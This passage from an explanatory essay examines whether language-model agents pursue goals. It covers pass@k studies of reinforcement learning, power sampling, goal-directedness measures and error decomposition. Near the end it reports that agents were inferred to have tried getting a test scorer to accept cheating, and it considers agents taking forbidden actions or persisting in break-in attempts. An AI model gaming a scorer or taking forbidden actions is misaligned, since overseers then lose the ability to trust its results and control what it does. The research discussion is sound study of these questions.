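However, the list of devices can prevent agreement. If it includes every possible computer program, as in Solomonoff induction, some of those programs work out what a cheese-seeking agent would do and then do it. As Orseau and colleagues point out, describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits, so no amount of evidence can favour "agent" by more than a fixed factor. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which counts against such imitations. Two observers with different lists may therefore come to predict all the same moves from the mouse and still disagree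 about whether to call it an agent.

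## Language-model agents

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a search engine or a command line, feed the results back to it, and train it by reinforcement learning to complete tasks. The finished agent still draws one token at a time, but random choices at each step don't rule out the system as a whole having a goal, as the example of the mouse moving at random in the resetting grid showed.

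### Simulators and their characters

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that a model trained only on text is like a law of physics. The laws of physics apply equally to a rock and to an animal looking for food. Similarly, one model can continue a speech by an ambitious politician or a table of rainfall. The politician in the text may have aims, but the model only produces a plausible continuation. The blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts this view of language models with the designs that earlier researchers had expected, such as an agent that pursues aims or an oracle that answers questions.

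This is close to the idea of a pure predictor in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. The essay's critics include a reader who wrote in a later review that its core thesis was wrong. The comparison with physics fits a model trained only on text much better than it fits an agent, because reinforcement learning changes the agent according to whether it completed its tasks.

Even so, the trained agent might be a sampler in a strict sense. With a pass-or-fail reward and a very weak KL penalty, ideal training would condition the original model on success, so the agent would do only things the original model could have done. If that model succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, training would add about ten bits of selection. Researchers disagree about whether real training does more than this conditioning.

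### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test compares the trained model with the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, on a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

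where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With two correct answers in ten attempts, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models generally overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

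| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur together because an average over problems does not show which problems changed. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 5.5%, and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first problem's rate to 90% and lowers the second's to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@256 falls to 50%.

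Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but doesn't add new ones. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though this check covered only two problems.

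A model can also reach the right number by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. Of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern.

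The results have exceptions. In a comparison of six training methods on the 821 problems, three ended slightly above the base model at k = 256, by at most 0.6 points. In a published list of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues point out that random tokens would solve any problem if k were astronomically large, so a limit on what a model can do depends on a budget. A budget of 256 attempts is about eight bits. Pass@256 is the success rate of best-of-256 with a perfect checker, so the table means that training did roughly what such a checker could have done, but for fewer problems.

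### Drawing differently from the same model

If training only concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favours, a better way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which uses no information about which answers are correct. They raised the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescaled, so that a response twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This is the formula that linked sampling to maximising, with the model's own log probability as the score and β = 3.

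Power sampling takes account of the whole responses an opening can lead to, whereas the common practice of lowering a model's "temperature" sharpens the probabilities of each next token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with probability 40%, and another leads to three responses with probability 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives the first opening a weight of 0.16 and the second 0.12, so the first is chosen 57% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the openings, 40% and 60%, gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so the first is chosen only 31% of the time.

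Computing the exact distribution would require adding up all possible responses. Karan and Du instead repeatedly picked a random point in a draft, rewrote everything after it, and used the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. This took about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single final answer was correct this often:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
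|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, power sampling closed 87% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, and low temperature alone closed two thirds of it. Power sampling's win over the trained model in programming is less impressive, since that model was trained only on mathematics. Power sampling also kept more variety than the trained model, and with many attempts per problem (high k) it solved as many mathematics problems as the base model. These results are strong evidence that the base model already contained most of what training appeared to add on these tests, but they don't show that training can never add more.

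### When training adds something new

The most widely used training method in these studies, GRPO, has a blind spot that helps to explain the results. It draws a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With one success in eight attempts, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no success.

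Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to fill this gap. They found the problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model. Yue and colleagues had also found that copying a stronger model extends what a weaker one can solve.

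*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that training can also teach behaviours that the base model would almost never produce, if the reward is sufficiently detailed and correct. This is unsurprising, because credit for partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. A target that takes 30 bits of selection needs about a billion attempts if only complete success counts. If the reward instead marks ten stages of three bits each, and the model keeps what it learned at each stage, it needs only about 80.

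Similarly, making each step more reliable can lead a model to produce long solutions that it almost never produced before. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes such gains as new abilities built from simpler tasks that the model could already do. One could equally describe them as sharpening, since the two descriptions differ only over what to call new.

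A model can learn to solve some new problems during training even if its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some initially unsolvable ones became solvable while others were lost. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems that the base model rarely solves. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), by contrast, finds that models forget easy problems as they learn hard ones. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that a better pass@k doesn't by itself show that a model can still solve the problems it could solve before.

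Studies of what changes inside the models tend to support the sharpening view. The work on primacy bias found that a model's internal representations stay largely the same throughout training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which output the model finally chooses, not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

### Agents that act over many turns

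Most of this evidence concerns single answers. An agent can use the result of one action to choose the next, and separate one-step attempts cannot replace this, however many there are. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first search for the director's name.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models on 100 questions of this kind, with up to 64 attempts and five rounds of searching. The base model solved 77, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a third model, trained to copy expert searches on the same practice questions, solved 73. On the first attempt, the base model did slightly better than the reinforcement-trained one (36.3% to 33.5%), so the reinforcement-trained model gained more from repeated attempts. On mathematics without tools, the base and reinforcement-trained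 models each solved 84 of 100.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training extended what the agent could do. The numbers are too small to support this conclusion on their own. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. The base model might also have solved more questions with more attempts, since a model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing it 64 times in a row. Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies that the base model already had.

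*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It uses four interactive tasks and varies the number of turns. The paper notes that the ProRL study of 2025 had already reported that prolonged reinforcement learning could extend a model's abilities on single answers. In its own experiments, the trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but only when they had enough turns. The table gives the share of tasks that a four-billion-parameter model completed in at least one of eight attempts.

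| Task | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Writing programs | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Using software tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying databases | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model acted better in only 42.8% of situations on the lake and 46.8% in programming. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. After such a mistake, the trained model crossed the lake 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the base model. In programming, it finished the program 38.5% of the time, and the base model did so 22.9% of the time.

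Training therefore improved recovery more than it improved ordinary choices. An inserted mistake is a disturbance under Flint's definition, and by that standard the trained agents pursue these tasks more robustly than the base models. The agents' weakness with few turns may depend on how they were trained. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns during training, the agents did better with few turns and about as well with the full number.

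They also measured how far the trained agent had moved from the base model on a set of command-line tasks. The base model gave the trained agent's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. But over whole successful runs, the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities reached about 228. If this is a natural logarithm, the trained model gave those runs about 10⁹⁹ times the probability that the base model did.

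That ratio measures how rare this particular text was. A run contains thousands of tokens of reasoning and commands, and a small, consistent change in wording adds up over all of them. Many other runs would complete the same task, so the base model might need far fewer than 10⁹⁹ attempts to succeed. Pass@k is the measure of how rare success was. As in Gao and colleagues' reward experiments, a large divergence is a poor guide to how much useful selection has taken place.

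By late 2026, neither side of the dispute had been shown to be right in general. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the question cannot be answered without knowing whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out the separate steps. In Qu's synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning failed to improve models that could do every step but never produced a complete solution. It worked once the models had a little practice in combining steps. Most of the results fit this account. Training on single answers with a pass-or-fail reward mostly concentrates probability on what the base model could already do, while partial rewards, outside examples and long interactions leave more room for something new. Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

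### Able but unwilling

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Task success alone can't measure this, because a weak model that uses its abilities fully may do worse than a strong one that barely uses them. Their measure therefore takes account of the model's abilities.

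Suppose a model can check its own calculations, and would complete 80% of a set of longer tasks if it used this ability fully. A model that made no effort would complete 20%. If the first model completes 60%, it has achieved two thirds of the improvement it is capable of. A weaker model that completes 40%, the most it can, has achieved all of the improvement it is capable of.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require several abilities at once. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Their method differs from maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour without first assessing what the system could have done.

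The weak point is the estimate of ability. A model may be able to do each part of a task but not combine them, and the shortfall would then look like unwillingness. Qu's experiments show that this happens, at least in small models. The measure also assumes that the goal in the instructions is the only one that matters. A model that stops early because it was trained to give short answers would score badly, even if it pursued brevity very consistently.

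*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behavioural measures of goal-directedness can be confounded by ability, since an agent may fail repeatedly only because it can't do the task. The researchers first gave an agent standard tests of ability, then altered its surroundings and added further goals. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An agent that heads for such a decoy is responding to something besides the goal it was given, although a decoy can also fool an agent that is trying its best.

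The same study used probes to look for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity before and after it reasoned. Probes can reveal a goal that isn't apparent from the agent's behaviour. As with the chess network, though, a probe alone can't show that the agent acts on the information.

### Systematic and random errors

Failures can also be evidence about goals. If an agent pursues the wrong aim, its errors should lean in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate such errors from random ones by running a model repeatedly on the same task. For an outcome x with a correct value t, the standard decomposition is

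average of (x − t)² = (average of x − t)² + variance of x.

The first term on the right is the squared bias, or systematic error, and the second is the random error. Hägele and colleagues call the random error's share of the total "error-incoherence". Suppose the correct value is 10.

| Outcomes, equally likely | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
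| 10 or 16 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 7 or 13 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of failures grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they think that size alone is unlikely to eliminate random failures. This is some evidence that capable systems will not always fail by skilfully pursuing a wrong goal.

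However, the random share of a model's error doesn't measure its total error. If a model's squared bias falls from 80 to 2 and its variance from 20 to 8, the random share rises from 20% to 80%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. The remaining systematic errors may also be the harmful ones. If a model fails harmlessly in a hundred different ways and deletes an important file once, most of its errors are random, but the deletion may be systematic.

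Neither systematic nor incoherent error is a reliable sign of whether a system has a goal. A clock that runs five minutes slow has a purely systematic error and no aim. An agent, on the other hand, might choose one of several aims at the start of each run and pursue it efficiently. Its errors would count as incoherent because its outcomes would vary widely between runs, even though each run was highly organised. This is plausible on the simulator reading, because a small difference early in the text could bring out a different character.

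This is compatible with the finding that trained agents are at their best late in a run. Zhu and colleagues compared how well two models continued from the same situations, while Hägele and colleagues examined the kinds of error that remained. An agent can recover from more of its mistakes and still fail unpredictably when it doesn't recover.

### Rates across runs and persistence within them

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research inferred that a group of OpenAI agents had been trying to get a test's scorer to accept cheating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This kind of inference relies on what agents do over the course of a run, whereas most evaluations report the share of runs in which some behaviour occurs.

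Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 30 of 100 runs. This 30% rate estimates how likely the behaviour is under those conditions, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. It is useful for deciding whether to deploy the agent, and comparing rates before and after a change can show what encourages the behaviour. But the rate can't show whether the agent was pursuing a goal.

Two different agents could produce this rate. Suppose each run offers ten opportunities to take the action. The first agent takes each one with a probability of 3.5%, regardless of what it did before, so about 30% of its runs contain at least one such action. The second adopts a forbidden aim in 30% of its runs and then takes every opportunity. The first agent will take five or more opportunities in only about one run in 90,000, and the second in three runs out of ten. A handful of complete records would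 therefore distinguish the two agents, which even thousands of these rates could not do.

An agent may still persist within a run without having a lasting aim. A language model's next output depends on its earlier output, so one unlikely choice makes similar choices more likely. If the text so far describes somebody breaking into a system, the most plausible continuation may be another attempt. The same process can also produce mere repetition, such as running a broken command again and again.

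Changing the situation can distinguish these cases. If someone blocks the agent's route and it finds another way to the same result, the result predicts its behaviour better than the previous action does. If someone removes the forbidden plan from the text and the agent soon returns to it, the text alone wasn't sustaining the plan. If the agent stops once the action no longer leads to the result, it was probably acting to get that result, like the mouse on the ice moving towards the cheese. An agent that passes these tests in one run may have an aim during that run. To find out whether the aim belongs to the trained model or only to the character it produced in that run, one would have to start many new runs with different openings and see how often the same aim returns.
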